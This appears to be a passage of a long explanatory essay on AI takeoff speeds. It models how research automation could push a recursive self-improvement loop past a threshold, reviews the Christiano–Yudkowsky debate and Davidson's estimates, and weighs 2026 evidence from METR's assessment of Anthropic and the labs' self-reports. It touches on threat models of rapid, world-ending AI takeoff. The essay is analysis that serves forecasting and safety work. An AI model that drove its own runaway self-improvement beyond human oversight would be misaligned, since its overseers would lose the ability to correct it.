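In this example, the warning that takes longest to arrive comes when the growth rate has risen the least. After five years at a loop strength of 1.1, the growth rate is about 45% higher than at the start. After two years at 1.5 it has more than doubled, and after one year at 3 it is four and a half times as high. But if loop strength kept rising during the five quiet years, the institute would lose much of that advantage.

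An error of 20% is also optimistic, given how widely published estimates disagree. Using one method consistently could still reveal a change. Any publication delay would add to the times above.

Monthly estimates would help most at high loop strengths, but they might not remove the delay. Parag and Donnelly's limit of about one generation time comes from infection counts, so it applies to AI only loosely. With a half-year loop, the equivalent delay would be about six months, and a loop strength of 3 would already have doubled the growth rate by then.

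## How suddenly the feedback can strengthen

How quiet the period before the threshold is depends on how fast the feedback loop strengthens, which depends on how quickly AI takes over research tasks as it improves. On the gradual view, AI takes over a few tasks at a time and the loop strengthens over years, while on the fast view, one modest advance could let AI take over most of them at once.

### Automating research one task at a time

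Suppose that research consists of many tasks, that all of them are essential, and that a laboratory's researchers divide their time evenly among them. AI then learns to do a share f of the tasks at negligible cost. The researchers move to the tasks that remain, each of which now gets more attention, so research effort rises by a factor of

1/(1 − f)

Effort doubles when AI does half of the tasks and rises tenfold when it does 90% of them. Automating the last tasks raises effort the most. Going from 90% to 95% doubles it, just as automating the first half did.

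This becomes a feedback loop if better AI can do more of the tasks. A natural guess is an S-curve, on which automation starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again as only the hardest tasks remain:

f = A^c/(1 + A^c)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, scaled to equal 1 when AI does half of the tasks, and c is the steepness of the curve. A threefold gain in efficiency raises AI's share of the tasks from half to nine tenths if c is 2, and from half to four fifths if c is 1.25.

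On this curve, a 1% gain in efficiency removes about c × f percent of the tasks that people still do, so it raises effort by about c × f percent. Multiplying by the return to research gives the loop strength:

k = (λ/β) × c × f

If the return is one, the loop passes the threshold when f reaches 1/c. The table shows what an observer would see at that moment. It assumes that λ and β are both 0.5 and that outside inputs triple every year, so efficiency also tripled each year before AI did any of the work.

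| Steepness c | Share of tasks automated at the threshold | Rise in effort due to AI | Yearly gain in efficiency at that rate | Time for loop strength to rise from 0.5 to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80% | 5 times | 6.4-fold | 11 months |
| 2 | 50% | 2 times | 4.2-fold | 5 months |
| 4 | 25% | 1.3 times | 3.5-fold | 2 months |

A steeper curve brings the threshold earlier and leaves less speedup to see beforehand. When c is 4, the loop crosses the threshold while people still do three quarters of the work, and by then the yearly gain has risen only from threefold to 3.5-fold. When c is below one, the loop never crosses the threshold, even if AI does 99% of the tasks and effort is a hundred times its old level.

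The loop also depends on automation continuing to spread. If automation stopped at half of the tasks, effort would stay at twice its old level, further efficiency gains would not increase it, and the strength of this loop would drop to zero.

### Costly AI labour and scarce chips

The example treats AI labour as almost free. But for effort to rise tenfold, AI has to do nine times as much work as the researchers, and that takes chips. A laboratory that can run only one AI worker per researcher could at most double its effort, even if AI could do nine tenths of the tasks. To go further, it would have to wait for better algorithms or more chips.

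The formula breaks down near full automation because it gives infinite effort. In practice, effort would depend on how many AI workers the chips could run, and loop strength would settle at the return to research, as in the simple model of full automation. Suppose the return is 0.8 and c is 2. Loop strength passes one when AI does about 63% of the tasks and keeps rising for a while, but it falls back to 0.8 once AI does everything, so the growth spurt would be temporary.

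A shortage of compute for experiments acts like a task that neither people nor AI can speed up. If a laboratory's chips can support only three times its present research effort, a loop with a c of 2 crosses the threshold at twice the present effort but soon reaches the limit. A loop with a c of 1.25 needs five times the present effort, so it can't reach the threshold unless better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need.

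The example also assumes that researchers switch to the remaining tasks immediately and do them equally well. If those tasks need senior researchers' judgement, freeing junior programmers from routine coding will add much less than the formula implies.

These complications mostly weaken or delay the loop. They don't determine how steep the curve is, and there is no good estimate of c for AI research. The arguments for gradual and sudden strengthening are largely about the value of c.

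### A slightly worse self-improver comes first

Christiano gave the best-known case for gradual strengthening in 2018. He argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI system would have nearly as large an effect. He therefore expected that before any AI system is excellent at improving itself, another will be mediocre at it and will already have sped up research. He thought history mostly fit this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

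He also defined "slow takeoff" precisely, as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post that criticises Christiano's argument, notes that his continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

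Yudkowsky replied in their 2021 debate that the mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or an hour, before the excellent one. He compared the two to reactors just below and just above the threshold. He also doubted that a system with 95% of the necessary technology would have even a tenth of the effect. He said that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contained little that earlier AI lacked, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

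Christiano is probably right about the order of events, but order alone doesn't give much warning. In the table, a laboratory always has a system with a loop strength of 0.5 before it has one at 1.0, but the gap is eleven months on the shallowest curve and two months on the steepest. Proponents of the gradual view need evidence that the curve is shallow or that AI will improve slowly along it to show that the approach would take years.

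### Bottlenecks in the economists' model

The 2017 economics paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models research as a set of essential tasks, few of which AI could do at the time. In one version, AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The same researchers then concentrate on fewer tasks, so the number of researchers per task grows exponentially. If AI took over a tenth of the remaining tasks each year, researchers per task would grow by 11% a year, and AI would take about 22 years to reach nine tenths of the work. Research speeds up, but growth settles at a steady rate rather than exploding.

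This result is gradual partly because the model assumes that AI automates a tenth of the remaining tasks each year, however well or badly research goes. In the S-curve example, faster progress speeds up automation, and this feedback can push the loop over the threshold.

Growth in the model can also explode before automation is complete, depending on how well tasks can replace one another. If plenty of work on one task can't make up for too little on another, growth won't explode while any essential task remains unautomated. If tasks can partly replace one another, partial automation may be enough. In one example, machines do half of the tasks in both research and ordinary production, and β is 0.5. Output then becomes infinite in finite time if a 1% improvement in ideas raises output by more than 0.5%. Charles Jones has since marked a mistake in the published proof and credits the economist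 Phil Trammell with a correct one.

Aghion and colleagues expect bottlenecks to matter even if AI does everything. They compare research to fishing, where AI may be a better fisherman but doesn't put more fish in the pond. They also point out that computers became more than a hundred billion times as fast between 1943 and 2016, yet economic growth didn't accelerate. Growth depends on the essential things that are hardest to improve, such as the efficiency of power stations, which the laws of thermodynamics limit.

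The history of computing is good evidence against a sudden jump in the whole economy. It is less relevant to AI research, which involves far fewer kinds of work, most of them done on computers. An AI laboratory could remove its own bottlenecks long before anyone removed those in housebuilding or medicine.

### Estimates from the compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, tried to quantify the transition. He measures progress in effective compute, which accounts for both the amount of training computation and the quality of the algorithms. He defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that getting from the first to the second would take a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute.

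The table gives his probabilities, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. The last column covers the case where training that AI takes 100,000 times less computation than his median estimate.

| Takeoff takes less than | Tasks across the economy | Tasks in AI research | Tasks across the economy, if training needs far less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
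| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks slower for AI research because it is measured from an earlier point. Davidson expected AI to automate its own field before the rest of the economy, so by the time it could do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it would already be speeding up research. He estimated that AI progress would be about 1.3 times as fast once AI did 20% of research tasks, and about 1.8 times as fast at 40%. The simple formula gives similar figures for effort, 1.25 and 1.67. In his simulations, AI's growing contribution shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

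Davidson's 10,000-fold gap implies a shallow curve. If an S-curve rises from 20% of tasks to 99% over that range, its steepness c is about 0.65. With a return to research of one, that is too low for spreading automation to carry the loop past the threshold. If the gap is only tenfold, c is about 2.6 and the loop crosses when AI does 38% of the tasks. The loop can cross only if the gap is smaller than about 400-fold. This conversion is rough because it treats effective compute as algorithmic efficiency and the economy's tasks as research tasks. It also leaves out the extra AI workers that better algorithms would allow, which Davidson's model includes.

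Davidson had reasons to think AI could do 20% of the work long before it can do the rest. AI has big advantages at some tasks, such as those with plenty of training data. He also estimates that machines may have already taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, through methods that fell far short of automating all of them. If AI spread in the same way over several decades, people might see only ordinary progress.

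Davidson called his probabilities "not robust". Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a version in which readers can enter their own assumptions. In 2023 Davidson gave a 65% chance that the software loop would sustain acceleration by itself, but by 2025 he and his co-authors gave about 50%. They also cite a newer estimate of 1.2 for the return to software research, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

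Their 2025 note treats how suddenly the transition happens as a separate question from whether progress accelerates afterwards. This distinction is useful because a sudden transition doesn't always lead to acceleration, and a gradual one can. A laboratory could hand research over to AI gradually and end up with a loop strength of 1.5, or do it within weeks and end up at 0.7.

### One missing ability

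The feedback could strengthen suddenly if a single weakness is holding AI back across most of research. Suppose AI can do 20% of the tasks, and another 70% all need one ability it lacks, such as keeping a project on course for weeks. Its test scores may keep rising, but f stays at 20% and effort at 1.25 times the human level. If the next model gains the missing ability, f jumps to 90% and effort rises eightfold. With a λ of 0.5, research progress immediately becomes 2.8 times as fast.

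*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an extreme version in which a single insight turns pattern-matching programs into true intelligence. AI would then go directly from far below human level to human level or beyond.

Such a jump would make the approach quiet, but the laboratory could hardly miss the arrival.

Proponents of the gradual view can fairly reply that weak versions of the missing ability would probably come first. A system that can keep a project on course for an hour should arrive before one that can do so for a month, and people would find uses for the earlier system.

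A weak version of an ability can be of little use. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes fewer than one project in 100. At 99% it finishes 37, and at 99.9% it finishes 90. Someone who counted only finished projects would see almost no progress until late, even though tracking errors per step would have shown the improvement coming. Real systems can catch some of their own mistakes, which makes the rise less steep, but steady improvement in one measure can still produce a steep rise in another.

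Davidson gives another reason to expect the feedback to strengthen suddenly. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and firms usually need years or decades to reorganise work so that a machine can do part of it. If AI improves faster than firms can reorganise, they may make little use of it until it can do the whole job. This applies less to AI laboratories, which he expects to adopt their own systems with fewer delays than other firms.

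### Chimpanzees, people and culture

People most often cite the difference between chimpanzees and humans as evidence that a small change can have such a large effect. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses, the connections between nerve cells, but humans have built reactors and gone to the Moon, while chimpanzees do no science. If AI development passes through a similar change, its usefulness could rise very suddenly. Davidson calculates that making an AI model three times as large would take about ten times as much training compute if its training data also tripled. This is the tenfold gap that implies a c of about 2.6.

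Christiano replies that the jump came in something evolution wasn't selecting for. Evolution favoured whatever helped an animal survive and reproduce at the time, so there was no pressure for chimpanzees to get better at science, even if that would eventually have helped them. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find useful general abilities early, when the systems that have them are still weak in other ways.

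Yudkowsky accepts that evolution and AI development differ, but he thinks the human case still shows that the jump is possible. A brain that evolved for making hand axes and outwitting rivals was general enough to design a nuclear reactor. Since evolution works by small genetic changes, a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have opened up a huge range of new abilities. He sees no reason why a similar change to an AI's design couldn't do the same.

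Much of the human advantage comes from cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps what earlier ones learned and adds to it. This process has something like a threshold, because a group that forgets discoveries as fast as it makes them never builds up knowledge. A modest improvement in learning or teaching could move a group past it.

The forum discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* asks whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. One commenter thinks this is likely, since otherwise it is hard to see how humans evolved. On this view, the important question is whether AI developers would overlook an equally simple and powerful change to their own systems.

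Researchers might for a time miss a change that suddenly strengthens the feedback, if it only helps in very large models or long projects, where experiments are expensive. But thousands of them are searching for this kind of improvement, whereas evolution is undirected. Today's models also learn from human writing, so they begin with much of what human culture has accumulated. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a good reason to take a jump seriously, but it is one case from a very different process and can't show that a jump is likely.

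### A proposed threshold of introspection

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose that current AI may lack a specific ability. They start from the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. He thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves, and the process could become "explosive". A machine that copies itself needs a working part and a description of itself to build from.

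Zhang and colleagues argue that a self-improving AI system needs something similar, which they call introspection. This is the ability to simulate its own workings well enough to choose what to change. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can use a complete description of its own code, and Zhang and colleagues build on his theorem to show that introspective programs are possible. They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every proposed change, whether it is an improvement.

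Zhang and colleagues argue that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can sometimes monitor their own reasoning, but there is no evidence that they have full access to their own workings. Zhang and colleagues connect this limit with the stalling of many self-improvement methods. In Self-Refine, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, relies on outside tests to tell whether a change helped.

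A subcritical loop would produce gains that level off, but such gains don't show that introspection is missing, because a model that judges its own answers unreliably would also stall. Zhang and colleagues call introspection a candidate necessary condition, and they say that Kleene's theorem alone doesn't show that current models lack it.

A laboratory's self-improvement loop can also work without any single system having a complete description of itself. Many AI systems can read the training code, try changes and measure the results, just as human researchers improve models whose inner workings they only partly understand. Introspection might make the loop much stronger, but the proposal includes no way to measure how close a system is to having it and no reason to expect it to arrive suddenly.

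## Where the feedback stands in 2026

No one has measured the loop strength of AI research directly. Researchers have tried to estimate it from how much faster AI is improving and how much AI helps the people who build it. The evidence from late 2026 suggests that the loop has strengthened quickly and is probably still below the threshold. But the best available estimate is so rough that changing one input can move it above the threshold.

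### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides the newest detailed evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's evaluators worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to data on training and compute, test results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, though they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

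The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and its best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it had lasted.

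Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the problem in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

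Salvaggio points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A reputation for fast progress could help such a sale. METR takes no payment for its assessments but depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, which fits poorly with the suspicion that the company is hyping its progress.

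In that August report, Anthropic said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version included more uncertainty. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The 1.97 figure is too uncertain to show whether research speed had doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already reached the company's early-warning level, though it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low.

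The test scores also fit more than one explanation. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and this matched the data quite well. A jump might come from one large model or one good idea, so a lasting change in slope is better evidence of feedback. METR warned that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

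If the doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress is real, its algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, because AI assistance speeds up research but doesn't directly supply more chips (Linch 2026, *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*). Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from better algorithms and half from more compute. If the compute half stayed the same, the algorithmic half had to triple for the total to double. If AI caused 80% of the increase, its help alone made algorithmic progress 2.6 times as fast.

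That is a large effect, but a one-off jump in research effort could produce it even if the loop were weak. The loop's strength depends on how much each further gain in capability adds to research.

### The 15% condition

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate this in September. They measured capability in points on the Epoch index and asked how much one extra point would have to increase research effort for the acceleration to sustain itself. Their calculation has four steps:

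1. They take the return to research to be one, on the assumption that efficiency and effort both triple each year.
2. Epoch's data show scores rising by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
3. At that rate, one point requires about 15% more efficiency. With a return of one, the loop therefore reaches the threshold if each extra point raises research effort by about 15%.
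4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point.

Opus 4.8 is also one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

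Dividing 9% by 15% gives a loop strength of about 0.6, or 0.56 without rounding. Cunningham and colleagues don't make this conversion, but it follows from their condition. At a loop strength of 0.6, subcritical multiplication would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow about 2.5 times as fast as it would without feedback.

Two of the economists, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration's weakest input is the fourfold gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that this was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI. The company expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of another staff survey, citing its sample size, its framing and people's difficulty in judging such effects accurately.

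Even an accurate answer would not measure the pace of research, because people's own work is only one input to it. If an agent writes an experiment's code in a minute, the experiment may still take a week to run. The calculation also combines the gain from Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model.

Those problems probably make the 9% estimate too high, but averaging over 16 points could make it too low. Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more to research than it used to. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each point would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

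The return to research is uncertain too. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a study of pretraining, while one estimate for all of model development is a tenfold gain each year. Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

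| Assumption | Gain needed per index point | Estimated gain per index point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 15% | 9% | 0.6 |
| AI doubles staff output instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% | 0.3 |
| The fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 15% | 19% | 1.1 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% | 0.4 |

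The calibration is therefore more useful as a method than as a verdict.

Newer staff polls don't clearly show that the return per point is rising. In October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive, three times the March figure. Dprkay puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, or about 17 points over those seven months. A threefold gain over 17 points is about 7% per point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.4. The comparison is crude, because the two polls differed and METR considers the October answers very weak evidence. But a large rise in reported productivity may not bring the loop closer to the threshold, because if the models also improved a lot over the same period, each point may have added no more than before.

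Cunningham and colleagues describe another method, based on spending instead of opinion. If laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, the share they spend on running AI researchers indicates how much research effort depends on AI labour. Older estimates of the trade-off between training a model and running it imply that one index point is worth about 15% to 30% more AI labour. At 30%, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 15%, even the whole budget would barely be enough.

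No laboratory publishes this share, and the estimates of the trade-off date from 2023. But Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. If they are right, this method puts the loop well below one.

### Does the Epoch index show the feedback?

Epoch AI's index shows no recent doubling in the industry's pace of progress. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch's data up to 1 September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

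Under the calibration's assumptions, better algorithms add about 7 points a year and growing training compute adds about 10. If a loop strength of 0.6 had already had its full effect, algorithms would add about 18 points a year, for a total of about 28. Epoch's index is rising at little more than half that rate.

A loop that reached 0.6 only recently would not have had its full effect yet. If loop strength rose steadily from zero to 0.6 over the 18 months to the middle of 2026, the Jones model, with λ and β both at 0.5, implies that the feedback added only one or two points to the index in the final year. Epoch's recent figures differ by about that much, so the index is consistent with both a loop strength of 0.6 and a much weaker loop.

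The rate of 29 points a year on METR's chart of Anthropic's models happens to be close to the eventual total of 28. If that trend is accurate, Anthropic's progress sped up too quickly for feedback from a loop of 0.6 to be the only cause. The most likely explanation is a sudden increase in research effort as staff adopted better agents, though a stronger loop is also possible. Anthropic's index may also not be comparable to Epoch's, because it includes models that the public can't use and because a company's score on its own version of the index could rise faster if it trained its models for those kinds of tests.

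Even a perfectly measured trend in test scores couldn't settle the question. Epoch also found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That change began almost a year before Anthropic released Claude Code, so progress can nearly double in speed without much help from AI agents. The trend might also stay steady while the loop strengthened, if companies bought fewer chips or hired fewer people at the same time. To identify feedback, researchers need to know what went into the research and how much progress the same people and chips would have made without AI.

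The tests are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are improving fast at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

GovAI's September paper divides an intelligence explosion into two parts: AI adds to the research workforce, and that workforce then builds better AI. The laboratories' figures mostly describe the first part. All the figures in the table are self-reported, including those for OpenAI's agents in *Research acceleration*.

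| Measure | Definition | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: merged code | Share of code added to the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic: code per engineer | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 in 2024 | 8 in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic: research that Claude "leads" | Share of AI research and development that Claude completes with only high-level supervision | About 1% in early 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
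| OpenAI: shorter research tasks | Estimated share of tasks needing two to four hours of human work that agents complete alone | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October 2026 |
| OpenAI: longer research tasks | The same for tasks needing four to eight hours | 13% in March 2026 | 35% in October 2026 |

The share of merged code is the best known of these measures, but it is one of the least informative about the feedback loop because programmers already spent much of their time deciding what to write and checking whether it worked. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The share of research that Claude leads is a better measure of automation, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

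Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next. It asked its models what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for the best model from November 2025 was 51%. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the result shows improvement between models but doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers.

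Claude's most striking results are on tasks with a clear score. In one test, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

In a less tightly specified project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, using about $18,000 of compute, whereas two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The transfer problem is the most important limitation because recursive self-improvement depends on gains that carry over to the next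 system.

In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In its October figures, agents working alone failed at about two thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which makes the claim look less dramatic. The two statements are compatible if the system needs a lot of human help. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

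OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with 60% of its people and the agents is as good as a full team without them, the agents are worth about two thirds more staff. The question was hypothetical and asked at a different company, but the implied gain is far below fourfold. People may judge AI's value more cautiously when they have to consider a trade than when they estimate how much faster they work.

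The companies are difficult to compare because they measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that research automation has no agreed yardstick, and that the statistics developers choose to publish may not be the ones that matter most. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, add that no laboratory systematically reports how much of a model's improvement came from AI-generated ideas. They also found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda.

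### How much of the gain reaches the final result

An increase in code can lead to a much smaller improvement in the product. A comment on a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, gives an example in which engineers spend half their time coding and every project needs a fixed amount of coding and other work. Even if coding became instant, they could finish only twice as many projects and so produce only twice as much code.

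Some of the extra code in the eightfold increase is therefore work that people would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic describes an example from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought a person would have needed four years to make them. Work like this is useful, but it may be worth much less to AI research than four years of an engineer's time.

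Gains on well-specified tasks may also fail to carry over to open-ended research. Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, reports weaknesses in both taste and execution in four attempts at autonomous research. Four attempts are too few to establish a general failure rate, but Anthropic also reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, even though Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment.

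The technologist Ramez Naam is more broadly sceptical. He argued against a fast takeoff in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), then turned in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to newly published data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. According to Naam, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. He thinks benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities because they consist of tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier.

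Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's report. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR said it saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident in that conclusion.

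Naam's evidence is good reason to distrust forecasts that assume benchmark trends carry over to real work, but it is weaker evidence about the feedback loop. Agents that finish a task only half the time can still speed up research if their work is quick to check. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled between March and October. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The acceleration METR found at one company and the slow growth Naam found at another could both be real.

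### The data economists want

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that laboratories could measure and, in most cases, publish without revealing much about their methods. The largest gaps are in the growth of algorithmic efficiency, how research spending is divided, and AI's direct contribution to new techniques.

| What laboratories could publish | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute for models since 2024, and efficiency gains at several model sizes | How fast algorithms are improving, and whether the gains depend on larger models |
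| Research spending over time, divided among staff, experiments and running AI researchers | How fast research effort is growing, and how much of it depends on AI labour |
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately | Which kinds of human work are growing or becoming scarce |
| The share of technical advances that AI produced, and AI's results on real training problems | AI's direct contribution to better models |
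| Randomised trials comparing researchers who use more and less capable models | How much each index point adds to productivity |
| Managers' estimates of progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both | Whether extra thinking can replace extra chips |
| Spending on data | Whether progress attributed to algorithms came from better data |
| Revenue, and how the cost of raising money changes as models improve | The strength of the financial loop |

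Randomised trials would address the weakest part of the calibration most directly. A laboratory could give a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others and compare their research. For the loop to sustain itself, a new model that scored five points higher than the old one would have to roughly double research effort, and a well-run trial could probably detect an effect of that size. The trial would have to count results that improved later models, because counting code or finished tasks would repeat the problems with the existing figures.

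Breaking down research spending would be simpler. If a laboratory spends 5% of its research budget on running AI researchers, its loop is far below the threshold by the spending method, while a figure near half would be a reason for concern. Companies may be reluctant to publish these numbers because they could show competitors where to invest. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of how fast its AI is improving.

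## Whether the fast-takeoff view can be tested in advance

An abrupt takeoff would show that the gradual view was wrong, but it is less clear what evidence could count against the fast view before any takeoff. Christiano raised this problem with Yudkowsky in a September 2021 conversation, published two months later (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand", so he didn't know what it ruled out.

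### The charge

The charge rests on three premises:

1. The fast-takeoff view predicts ordinary progress until shortly before takeoff.
2. The gradual view also predicts ordinary progress, or something close to it, for most of that time.
3. An observation counts against a view only if a rival view made that observation more likely.

If all three are true, nothing that people see before takeoff can count against the fast view.

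Yudkowsky came close to granting the first two. In the comments under his transcript with Christiano, he described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. He added that both would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines on graphs, so their forecasts would often match.

But the second premise is true only for a while. On the gradual view, AI transforms the economy for years before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano's 2018 definition of slow takeoff requires the world economy to double over four years before it first doubles in one year, so under that definition the two views contradict each other.

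The fast view can also be proved wrong earlier than the slow view. If the world economy completed a four-year doubling before takeoff, everyone could see that Yudkowsky was wrong. Christiano would be wrong only if the economy doubled within a year, or AI ended the world, before any four-year doubling was complete, and either event would itself be the abrupt takeoff.

Strong evidence against the fast view could therefore arrive early, but strong evidence for it would probably come late. Yudkowsky noticed this in a second conversation, published three days after the first, which also included Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky 2021). He said that if Tesla were preparing to build a factory that could duplicate itself, down to its chips and mined materials, the world would clearly be following Christiano's path. He thought some signs would also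 favour his own view, but that they would come late.

### Three meanings of "untestable"

People who call the fast-takeoff view untestable may mean that no observation could count against it, that nobody has made the right measurements, or that decisive evidence would come too late to be useful.

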